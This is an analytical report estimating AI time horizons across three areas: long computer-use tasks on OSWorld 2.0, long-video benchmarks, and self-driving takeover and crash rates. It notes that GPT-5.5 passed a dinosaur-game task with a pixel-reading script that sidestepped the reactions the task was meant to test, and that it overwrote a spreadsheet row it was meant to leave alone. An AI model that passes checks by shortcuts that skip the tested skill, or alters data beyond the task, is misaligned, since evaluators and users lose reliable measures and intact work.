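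The leading models' scores were also very close. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.1%, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev, and Fable 5 scored 86.0% in the August rankings. OSWorld-Verified scores were no longer much help in judging which model was better, or in predicting how agents would handle tasks longer than a few minutes.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed this with *OSWORLD 2.0*, a set of 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a human about 1.6 hours, 48 times the median in the original. Two annotators timed each task, and each recorded a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers took the geometric mean of the two ranges' midpoints, so the times are fairly coarse.

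In one task, the agent has to claim back the costs of a trip to a conference and a talk. It reads a reimbursement policy to find the right account codes, collects receipts from an email inbox and matches them to charges in a bank account. The claim also needs an employee number, which appears only in an old expense report. One run took 493 steps in five applications.

Of the 108 tasks, 62 require a browser. Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites for the benchmark, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and Booking.com, because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In others the agent has to notice that something is missing and ask a simulated user.

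Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, completing 20.6% of tasks at about $72 each. GPT-5.5 completed 13% at about $25 each.

### Success by length of task

Yuan and colleagues published success rates by human time for four models, though not for Opus 4.8:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
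| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model finished any of the longest tasks. But among tasks that take people less than about 137 minutes, length made little difference to the two best models. GPT-5.5 completed six of the 25 shortest tasks and four of the 24 in the third-shortest group, which take people several times as long.

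Some tasks that people finish quickly were hard for every agent. Yuan and colleagues called a task hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available points on average. By that standard, 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. They concluded that METR's software findings apply only partly to computer use. The 44% figure probably overstates how many of the shorter tasks are hard for the best agents, because two of the five models averaged only about 22% of the points over the whole benchmark, which lowered the averages.

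Running out of steps was not the main reason for the low scores. Yuan and colleagues tested each model with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks at all three. Opus 4.7, using one action per step, completed 4.6% at 150 steps, 13% at 300 and 13.9% at 500, according to the leaderboard on *OSWorld 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark. In cybersecurity, by contrast, raising the token budget kept lengthening the time horizon.

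### Why agents fail on the long tasks

Yuan and colleagues found that the agents could mostly operate the programs and write code but were bad at keeping track of the task over hundreds of steps.

In a purchase-order task, a manager changed the budget and the approved supplier by message while the agent was filling in the form. Agents tended to keep following the original rules. In a visa task, the applicant's financial certificate showed $12,000 but the program cost $18,000, and weaker agents submitted the application instead of asking for a new certificate. Agents also lost details they had read earlier, such as the exact amounts for an expense claim.

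The models rarely checked their work. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes or repairing them. Runs often ended with a result that looked plausible but was wrong in some detail. GPT-5.5 labeled the failures in each run, and people checked the labels. By these labels, 84–95% of runs had an error of this kind, depending on the model, and 75–83% stopped too early.

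Trouble reading or locating things on the screen was less common, affecting 20% of GPT-5.5's runs, 46% of Opus 4.7's and 61% of MiniMax M3's. GPT-5.5's figure was low partly because it relied mainly on code or on editing files directly in 71% of the tasks, so it had less to click on. Opus 4.7 did so in 14%.

A few tasks fail because of the screenshot loop itself. On a hotel-booking site, for example, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the screen. The model locates the close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. The agent needs to react faster, watch the screen continuously, or find a way around the pop-up, since clicking more accurately doesn't help.

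Later results also suggest that clicking is no longer the main obstacle. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right place on a detailed screen of professional software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, so errors fell by about two-thirds. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of points the models missed fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. That share should have fallen much further if clicking still caused most failures.

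Horizons are harder to measure when models work through code, because the human times come from people using the interface, and a script can do an hour of clicking in a few seconds. In a task based on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, and passed without the quick reactions the task was meant to test. Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in some way in 45 of the 108 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 27.

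Shortcuts could make the horizon look longer than it is for work that must be done through the screen. They can also cause errors. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row that was supposed to stay unchanged. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval for one of the purchases.

### A rough conversion to horizons

No group appears to have published a time horizon for OSWorld 2.0, but METR's shortcut for estimating one from an overall score gives a rough idea of its length. The calculation below is only an illustration, since it assumes a slope (β) of 0.6 and treats every task in a benchmark as if it took the median time.

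Suppose a model in early 2025 scored 40% on the original OSWorld, where the typical task takes 2.8 minutes by METR's adjusted timing. Its log-odds of success would be −0.41, which puts its horizon 0.68 doublings below the typical task, at about 1.7 minutes. Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the typical task takes 96 minutes. Its log-odds are −1.35, which puts its horizon 2.2 doublings below the typical task, at about 20 minutes. In this example, the horizon grew about twelvefold even though the score fell by about half, because the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer.

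Success rates change little across the shorter tasks, which casts doubt on the second figure. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a horizon of about 11 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, it should complete about 37% of 20-minute tasks and 12% of 110-minute ones. It actually completed 24% of the tasks in the first group in the table and 17% in the third. If 20 and 110 minutes are typical lengths for those groups, the slope is only about 0.2, below the minimum of 0.25 that METR required. Extending that flatter line to a 50% success rate would give a horizon of 16 seconds.

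A horizon of 16 seconds can't be right, because R&D World lists a score of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks take people minutes. The flat stretch could also be partly luck, since it is based on six successes in one group and four in the other. On the older benchmark, the models score well above 50% on short tasks and well below 50% on long ones, so their horizons should lie between those lengths.

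| Model | OSWorld-Verified score | Implied horizon | OSWorld 2.0 score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13 minutes | 13.0% | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 18 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |

Typical tasks in one set are 48 times as long as in the other, yet the two sets give nearly the same horizons. This makes a slope of 0.6 look reasonable for tasks that take between two minutes and an hour and a half, even if it describes the results within OSWorld 2.0 poorly. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, because the newer tasks also involve more hidden information and stricter grading. A horizon of 10 to 20 minutes for the best models of June 2026 is plausible only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

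### Full and partial completion

Scores reported after June are far higher, but many of them measure partial credit rather than completed tasks. OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for the share it passes. The expense claim that took 493 steps earned a partial score of 0.76 but counts as a failure.

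Full completion is a demanding standard. An agent that independently passed each of a task's 27 checkpoints 97.5% of the time would complete only about half of its tasks. Many jobs also require every step to be correct. For example, an expense claim with one wrong account code may be returned. But a reviewer might fix one error in a minute, so a result with a single mistake can still be very useful.

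OpenAI's partial scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra cover only the tasks in the benchmark's August release that work without internet access. They can't be compared with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8, which isn't a partial score. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%.

The table gives the main results up to early December 2026. Results without a link to Snorkel AI or Yuan and colleagues come from the developers themselves, mostly as collected by Steel.dev.

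| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Developer's own result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
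| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | 70.5% | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 69.2% | Offline tasks only |

Small differences between these systems' scores mean little. The two Opus 5 runs used the same effort setting but differed by 13 percentage points in full completion. Meta reported 32.0% for its own Muse Spark 1.3, seven points below the figure on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, which may account for some of these gaps.

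Partial scores are also a poor guide to full completion. Simular Sai earned more partial credit than Muse Spark 1.3 but finished far fewer tasks. Systems with partial scores of 68–73% completed between 28% and 39% of the tasks, so Astra, with a partial score of 72.6%, probably completed a similar share. The same rough conversion would give Astra a time horizon of about half an hour to an hour. Treating its partial score as a success rate would instead give nearly five hours.

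Astra is also faster than its predecessor, though speed doesn't count toward the horizon. In OpenAI's simulations of waiting times, it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How far computer use has caught up

Opus 5's two results, 31% and 44%, convert to horizons of about 40 and 75 minutes. In March 2025, the best model METR had tested had a horizon of about an hour on software tasks. Opus 5 was out by September 2026, when OpenAI compared it with Astra, so computer use trailed software by about a year and a half, somewhat less than the two years METR had estimated.

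The ratio between the two horizons shrank less clearly than the lag in months. If the best software horizon is now 40 hours, it is about 30 to 60 times as long as the computer-use horizon, compared with 40 to 100 times in 2025. The lag fell partly because software horizons now double faster, so the same ratio corresponds to a shorter lag.

If the computer-use horizon was 1.7 minutes in March 2025 and 40 to 75 minutes in September 2026, it doubled 4.5 to 5.4 times in 18 months, or once every 3.3 to 4 months. That is close to the recent pace in software. So computer use did not stagnate, a possibility METR had left open, but there is little sign that it grew much faster than software. The comparison depends on an assumed starting score, a change of benchmark and a software horizon based mostly on estimated human times. An error of a factor of two at either end would change the doubling time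 by roughly two to five weeks, enough to hide a modest narrowing of the gap with software or to make one appear when there was none.

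## Understanding long videos

Most models receive a video as a series of still images, much as a computer-use agent receives a screen. In a typical video benchmark, the model answers multiple-choice questions using these frames, sometimes with subtitles or sound. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, has 2,700 four-option questions about 900 YouTube videos. The videos are either under 2 minutes, 4 to 15 minutes, or 30 to 60 minutes long.

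LongVideoBench has 6,678 questions about 3,763 videos, which last from 8 seconds to an hour. LVBench has 1,549 questions about 103 videos and tests memory over much longer footage, according to *Finding the Right Evidence* (2026). *CG-Bench* (2024) has 12,129 questions, and annotators also marked the parts of the video that contain each answer.

METR found a weak link between a video's length and difficulty, so a horizon calculated by treating that length as the human time may be misleading, even though the length is exact.

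### From seven minutes to seventeen hours

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of Video-MME's questions about short videos and 67.4% of those about long ones. The short videos last 81 seconds on average and the long ones 41 minutes, a difference of 4.9 doublings. The model's log-odds of success fell from 1.50 to 0.73, a slope (β) of only about 0.16 per doubling. At that rate, its score would drop to 50% for videos about 17 hours long, although no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour.

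Thomas Kwa's earlier, preliminary chart put Gemini 2.5 Pro's video horizon at about 5,000 minutes, which was 60 times too high because of a unit conversion error. Kwa found the error after Ryan Greenblatt questioned how a benchmark of videos up to an hour long could support such a figure. The corrected horizon was about 80 minutes.

Greenblatt also objected to using the video's length at all, because people can skip to the relevant part, search a transcript or watch at double speed. He guessed that a practiced person would need only 5 to 10 minutes to answer a question about an hour-long video. Kwa had looked at one question about a long video and thought answering it would take about three minutes with a searchable transcript.

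The table shows how much this matters by combining Gemini 1.5 Pro's two scores with three possible human times. Fu and colleagues had people find the least footage needed to confirm an answer, and the second row uses the median lengths. The third row assumes that people watch short clips in full but spend only five minutes on a long video. The last column corrects for lucky guesses, as METR's method does.

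| Human time based on | Short videos | Long videos | Score falls to 50% | Horizon corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 1.3 minutes | 41 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Footage needed | 26 seconds | 15 minutes | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| Skipping through | 1.3 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 minutes | 7 minutes |

The first two rows have slopes below 0.2, under METR's minimum of 0.25. The third has a slope above 0.4, so the time people take to answer a question might predict its difficulty reasonably well even though video length does not. METR also raised this possibility but could not find timings of people answering video questions.

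### Why a longer video isn't a longer task

In one Video-MME question, the model has to work out how a man was injured. He gets hurt about three and a half minutes into the video and reappears after 27 minutes. The model would have to find and connect the two scenes even if they were only a minute apart. This fits METR's suggestion that length predicts difficulty only when it adds steps.

Irrelevant footage could also hide a real effect of length, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 CG-Bench questions and compared its success with the length of the marked footage. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in relevant footage would lower the success rate by only about nine points.

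This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many CG-Bench questions hardly depend on the video, so its length can't matter much. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks by withholding parts of the input. On CG-Bench, a model that saw only the questions and answer options scored 48%, compared with 57% for one that also saw 32 frames. Models also kept 87% of their accuracy when all the frames came from one tenth of the video.

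Many other benchmarks have the same weakness. Across 51 of them, models kept a median of 78% of their accuracy when given a tenth of the video, and 96% when the frames were in random order. Fu and colleagues had tried to prevent this in Video-MME by removing questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer from the text alone, after which it scored below 15% without the video. By 2026, a newer model scored 52% on Video-MME without seeing any video.

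*Video-MME-v2* (2026) gives clearer evidence that steps matter more than length. Its videos average 10 minutes, a quarter of the average in the original benchmark's long group. Some of its questions come in chains of four, each building on the previous answers. All five models with plotted results became less accurate from the first question to the last. The later questions are harder by design, but all four concern the same video, so its length can't explain the decline. With access to the sound, Gemini 3 Pro answered 66% of all the questions correctly, compared with 95% for human experts.

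### How much video models can take in

A single "video horizon" would mix up how much footage a model can take in, how its accuracy changes as videos get longer, and how long a person would need to answer the questions. Benchmarks measure the first two, but not how long a person would need.

Early models could process only a small share of a long video's frames. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V received 10 frames per video, or one every four minutes of an average long video, and GPT-4o received 384. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take one frame every two seconds, or over 1,200 for a 41-minute video.

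A year later, Gemini 2.5 Flash could process an hour-long video, but a two-hour one exceeded its limit of about a million tokens, according to *Cambrian-S* (2025). *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin et al., 2026) tested models on videos of up to 261 minutes by giving most of them 128 frames per video, which is about one every two minutes for the longest. A model can accept a video of any length if enough frames are skipped, so the length it accepts is a poor measure of how much of the video it processes.

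Giving a model more frames from a video improves its score on some benchmarks. Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 from 32 frames per video up to 600, the most a single request allowed. Its score rose from 57% to 75% on LVBench, but only from 81% to 85% on Video-MME. On HourVideo, another long-video benchmark, its score stayed between 23% and 26%, where guessing would score 20%.

Developers have also found ways around the limit. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) reports on a video-understanding competition in which two teams had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe short segments of hour-long videos and then reason over the descriptions. Results were much better than the previous year's, though the test had only 59 questions about seven videos.

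More recent agents can search a video by skipping through it, as a person would. On the questions that Song and colleagues used in both tests, Opus 5 scored about 20 points higher with search tools than with a fixed set of frames. Agents that extracted more images did not always score higher. On videos longer than ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra typically extracted 53 images and answered 67% of the questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5.1 extracted 1,060 and answered 51% correctly. All the agents worked from copies with at most 1,024 frames, so they could not inspect every moment of a long video.

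### Newer models still do worse on longer videos

Overall accuracy has improved since 2024, but models still do worse on longer videos. METR noted that GPT-4o scored only 10 points lower on LongVideoBench's longest videos than on its shortest. *HIMMEL* (2026), a paper on a method for processing long videos, reports a larger drop for GPT-5.4, from 87.3% on clips of 8 to 15 seconds to 64.7% on videos of 10 minutes to an hour. Gemini 3 Pro fell by about as much. If typical lengths in the two groups are 11 seconds and 25 minutes, GPT-5.4's slope is still only about 0.19, because the range covers seven doublings.

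Stronger models may show a larger drop as videos get longer because they have improved most on short clips. In *DataVista* (2026), a test on videos that present data, GPT-4o scored between 55% and 58% at every length. GPT-5 did better throughout, but fell from about 68% on shorter videos to 59% on those over nine minutes. Subtitles cut GPT-5's gap between the shortest and longest videos from 8.9 points to 1.4, which suggests it had mostly lacked information. But they barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on the longest videos.

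Song and colleagues provide some of the latest results, from a set of 840 questions chosen because models had struggled to answer them through shortcuts. The agents in this table could use tools to examine the videos:

| Video length | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| 30 seconds–2 minutes | 76% | 67% | 66% |
| 2–10 minutes | 74% | 69% | 65% |
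| Over 10 minutes | 67% | 51% | 47% |

Opus 5's score drops below 50% on videos longer than ten minutes, but that doesn't mean its horizon is ten minutes of human work. Human volunteers scored 55% on the whole set, lower than all three agents, and there are no figures for how long the volunteers took.

Length may not explain all of these declines. Fu and colleagues asked more reasoning questions about long videos and more questions about recognizing objects and actions in short ones. *OmniCompass* (2026) warns of similar differences in its own comparison. All ten models it tested were worse at finding a particular moment in long videos than in short ones, but length had a less consistent effect on other tasks.

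### Plots, brief events and counting

Some questions do require more work when the video is longer. Following the plot of a longer film, for example, means keeping track of more events and connecting them. In *Video-HolmesV2* (2026), which tests reasoning about films, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 82.8% on videos of 10 to 20 minutes to 66.5% on films of 60 to 150 minutes. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, the slope is about 0.32, above METR's minimum. At that slope, the score would reach 50% at about seven hours of film, which is again far beyond the data.

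Brief events become harder to find as videos get longer, because frames taken further apart are more likely to miss them. *Moment-Video* (2026) reports that models' average accuracy on questions about such events fell from 22% for clips of 10 to 20 seconds to 4% for videos over three minutes. The drop may partly reflect how many frames the models received.

Counting is the most similar in structure to a long software task. Suppose a model handles each object correctly 98% of the time, and one mistake makes the total wrong. It would get the right total 82% of the time for 10 objects but only 30% of the time for 60. If a ten-minute video has 10 objects and an hour-long one has 60, the slope is about 0.9, which is steeper than on METR's software tasks.

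Results from real models fit this pattern. *FCMBench-Video* (2026), a test on videos of documents, found that as videos grew from 20 to 60 seconds, performance fell most on counting documents and stayed fairly stable on identifying their type. A model that misses one document gets the total wrong, even if it recognizes all the others. In *Cambrian-S*, models had to count objects across room tours joined into one long video. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.5% on Video-MME but only 10.9 out of 100 on counting in hour-long videos, scored by how close the answer is to the true number. Its answers leveled off at a small number regardless of how many objects there were.

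A method that updates the model as it watches can avoid this decline. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports stable performance on the same kind of counting as videos lengthen from 10 minutes to two hours. But *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) shows that a method can score well by exploiting how the videos are joined, without counting over a long period. It recommends using natural, continuous recordings instead.

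Gu and colleagues did so, with questions about counting, the order of objects and places, and the camera's movement. Open models averaged 35 out of 100 on videos under ten minutes and 26 on those over two hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 52 to 41, while GPT-5.4 scored 33 and 35. Most questions have four options, so several models already scored close to chance on the shortest videos and could not fall much further.

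Their ordering questions show one reason length matters. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B correctly ordered objects by first appearance 50% of the time, but by last appearance only about 30% of the time. The model only has to note an object's first appearance once, but it may have to keep updating the last appearance until the video ends.

People can't skip most of the video in counting tasks either, so video length should be a better guide to how long people take on these tasks than on ordinary video questions. Calculating a horizon would still require timing people and deciding how accurate a count must be to pass.

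## Self-driving and the distance between human interventions

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Sometimes the driver has to take over, which the industry calls a disengagement. METR converted records of disengagements into a time horizon by counting an hour of driving without one as success at an hour-long task. It calculated how long a human would take for each drive by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

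A long drive is no harder per minute than a short one, but it has more minutes in which something can go wrong. METR therefore needed only the mean time between failures, which here is the average driving time between takeovers, and didn't have to assume a slope as it did for many benchmarks.

### From miles to hours

Suppose the chance of a takeover in the next minute is always the same, however long the car has been driving. If M is the mean time between failures, then:

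chance of driving for time t without a takeover = e^(−t ÷ M)

The 50% horizon is the time at which this chance equals one half. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t ÷ M = ln 2, so:

50% time horizon = M × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × M

The horizon is shorter than M because a few very long stretches without a takeover pull the average up. For a success rate p other than 50%, ln(1 ÷ p) replaces ln 2. Physicists use the same formula for the half-life of a radioactive atom, and the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed it for language-model agents.

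If a car needs a takeover every 400 miles on average, with equal city and highway mileage, the 200 city miles take 6 hours 40 minutes and the 200 highway miles take 3 hours 20 minutes. M is therefore 10 hours.

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 hours |
| 80% | 2.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 36 seconds |

A 50% horizon of nearly seven hours is longer than most people drive in a day, but someone who drives this car for an hour a day would still have to take over about three times a month. If nobody were ready to take over, some of those occasions could end in a crash. Unlike a programmer, who can discard a failed attempt at a software task and try again, a passenger can't undo a crash. The useful measure of a driverless car is therefore how far it can go with almost no chance of failure, and that is hard to infer from a 50% horizon.

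The 50% figure also depends more than the 99% figure on the assumption of a constant failure rate. Some roads are much harder than others. If half of all trips were on roads with 0.19 takeovers an hour and the other half on roads with 0.01, the average would still be one takeover every 10 hours. The 50% horizon would rise from 6.9 hours to 11.6, because trips on the easy roads would rarely fail, while the 99% horizon would stay at 6 minutes.

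### METR's 2025 estimate

METR used data from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where Tesla owners volunteer records of their drives. METR left out software versions with few city or highway miles and gave the two kinds of road equal weight. The resulting doubling time was 20 months, or about 0.6 doublings a year, which means 3.5-fold growth in three years. Thomas Kwa's preliminary chart had shown roughly sixfold growth over three years, which works out to a doubling every 14 months.

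Contributors are not typical drivers. They log problems on the car's own screen during a trip, and the site gives the top contributors weekly recognition, according to Fortune (2025). METR noted that people may use FSD only where they know it works well. The average distance between critical takeovers also varies widely by location. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth's analysis of the site's data from June 2026, gives 2,524 miles in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. If contributions shifted from California to Texas, the overall average could rise severalfold without any change in the software.

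Drivers also have to judge how to classify each intervention. The site calls a takeover critical if the driver did it for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator isn't a disengagement at all. Two people may disagree about whether the car would have braked in time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed.

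METR thought a more serious problem was that Tesla's horizon did not represent the best available system, since Waymo, Google's sister company, was probably far ahead. METR used Tesla's data because Waymo did not publish the data needed to calculate its horizon.

### Faster growth since 2025

Roth's figures for more recent versions of FSD show a large improvement:

| FSD version | Miles per critical takeover | Drives with no critical takeover | Drives with no takeover at all |
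|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

The figure for version 14.1 is the least reliable. Tesla gave that version only to early-access users, and Roth argues, plausibly, that a small number of unusually clean drives produced the peak. Roth's argument that the fall from 14.1 to 14.2 can't be a real decline is weaker. Roth says the share of drives without a critical takeover "barely moved", from 99.8% to 98.9%, but the share with one rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%. That rise is consistent with the fall in distance between interventions, and neither measure can show whether the software or the mix of drivers changed.

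Growth on this measure has sped up even if version 14.1 is excluded. Roth gives 128 miles per critical takeover for a version dated to the start of 2022 and 395 for version 13.2.9, which Tesla released in May 2025. (Fortune put the second figure at about 340.) Roth's figures imply a doubling about every two years, close to METR's estimate. A year later, version 14.3 averaged 1,750 miles, a doubling about every six months. Miles per critical takeover rose about fourfold between versions 13.2 and 14.3 both in cities and overall, so a shift toward highway driving doesn't explain the gain.

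Roth's fit gives a doubling time of 0.97 years, but it places version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, about a year too early. Correcting the date makes the earlier growth slower and the recent growth faster. From early 2022 to mid-2026, the distance between interventions doubled about every 14 months.

At METR's assumed speeds, 1,750 miles takes about 44 hours, so version 14.3 has a 50% horizon of about 30 hours and a 99% horizon of about 26 minutes. Version 13.2.9's horizons are close to those of the 400-mile car, which are 6.9 hours and 6 minutes.

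It is too early to call a doubling every six months a new trend, because nearly all of the gain came in one step between versions 13 and 14, and the difference between 14.2 and 14.3 is within the margin of error. Takeovers overall have also hardly become rarer. The share of drives without any takeover rose only from 80% to 83% between versions 13.2 and 14.2, then fell to 65% with 14.3, a drop Roth attributes mainly to one faulty build. Either the reasons for takeovers became less serious, or contributors became less inclined to call them critical.

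The measure also depends on counting failures, which are becoming rare. For version 14, 76% of individual contributors' records contain no critical takeover. Only 17 people had usable records for both versions 13 and 14.

Tesla began giving version 15 to early-access users in November 2026. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Tesla says critical interventions fell 25-fold but doesn't give the baseline. If the baseline were version 14.3, the average would now be about 44,000 miles between critical takeovers. Version 14.1 looked far better among early users than its successors did after a wide release, so Tesla's claim needs to be checked against data from ordinary drivers.

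### California's reports

California offers what looks like a better series, because companies that test self-driving cars there have had to report takeovers every year. Waymo's average distance between takeovers rose from 5,600 miles to 11,000 in a year, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 miles for 2020. The distance therefore grew more than fivefold in three years, doubling about every 15 months.

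Then the trend breaks down. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these figures for 2025:

| Company | Test miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Waymo's figure was about a third lower than in 2020, although by 2025 the company was running a large commercial service with no drivers. Its cars almost certainly hadn't become worse. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies don't have to report takeovers in driving under a commercial deployment permit. Once a company's established system moves into commercial service, the remaining test miles probably involve more new software, vehicles and roads. Nuro's average fell by two-thirds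 in a year, from 2,044 miles, and a change in what it was testing could explain some of that too.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Companies have also used different definitions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts any event that ends automated driving, a broader category than the safety-related events in some of the state's rules.

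California has now dropped this measure. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that takeover reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Rules the DMV announced in April 2026 require a report only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, so the old and new counts will measure different things.

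Tesla is missing from these reports. According to CBT News, it logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025 and only 562 since 2016, so nobody can check the volunteers' data against an official series. The volunteers' average for California, 345 miles, is about 1/56 of Waymo's. The two figures involve different definitions and drivers, but these differences are probably too small to explain a gap that large, so the comparison supports METR's view that Waymo was well ahead.

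### Cars with no driver

When nobody is at the wheel, there are no takeovers of the usual kind to count, and the available data are crashes per mile. Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in January 2026. In July it announced 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By early September the announced total was 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

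In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in federal reports over nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about one every 83,000 miles. Three crashes a month occurred from May to July, so Tesla evidently didn't count all of them as "notable". The federal reports can include very minor contact, which police records of human crashes mostly miss, so the rate alone doesn't support the claim in Motorhead's title.

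The reports also show that cars sometimes get human help during driverless miles. In three of the driverless crashes, a remote operator was steering the car. A remote operator was also steering in two crashes from before the monitors left. According to four of these five reports, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Each of those rescues would count as a failure in measuring a time horizon, even if no crash followed.

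Tesla's latest total, announced on 2 December, is 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving, so it can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier driverless totals.

Waymo has far more data. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

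| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The comparison comes from Waymo, but it uses public crash reports and published methods. It adjusts the human crash rates for where Waymo drives and, for injuries, for crashes that people don't report to the police. It can't adjust for some other factors, such as the time of day. The serious-injury rate is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily.

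### Takeovers and human crashes

Across the US, Waymo cites police records of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, which means an average driver crashes about once every 303,000 miles. The often-quoted figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles is lower because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Deaths are much rarer, at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

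The table below shows several of these rates converted into 50% horizons with the constant-failure formula. The assumed speed is 30 mph for Waymo and the human drivers compared with it, and 40 mph (the average for equal city and highway mileage) for the rest.

| Driver | Event that counts as failure | Miles between events | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD 14.3 | Critical takeover | 1,750 | 30 hours |
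| Waymo's California test cars, 2025 | Reported takeover | 19,234 | 440 hours |
| Average US driver | Police-reported crash | 303,000 | 5,300 hours |
| People in Waymo's areas | Injury crash | 265,000 | 6,100 hours |
| Waymo without a driver | Injury crash | 1.5 million | 34,000 hours |
| All US drivers | Death | 91 million | 1.6 million hours |

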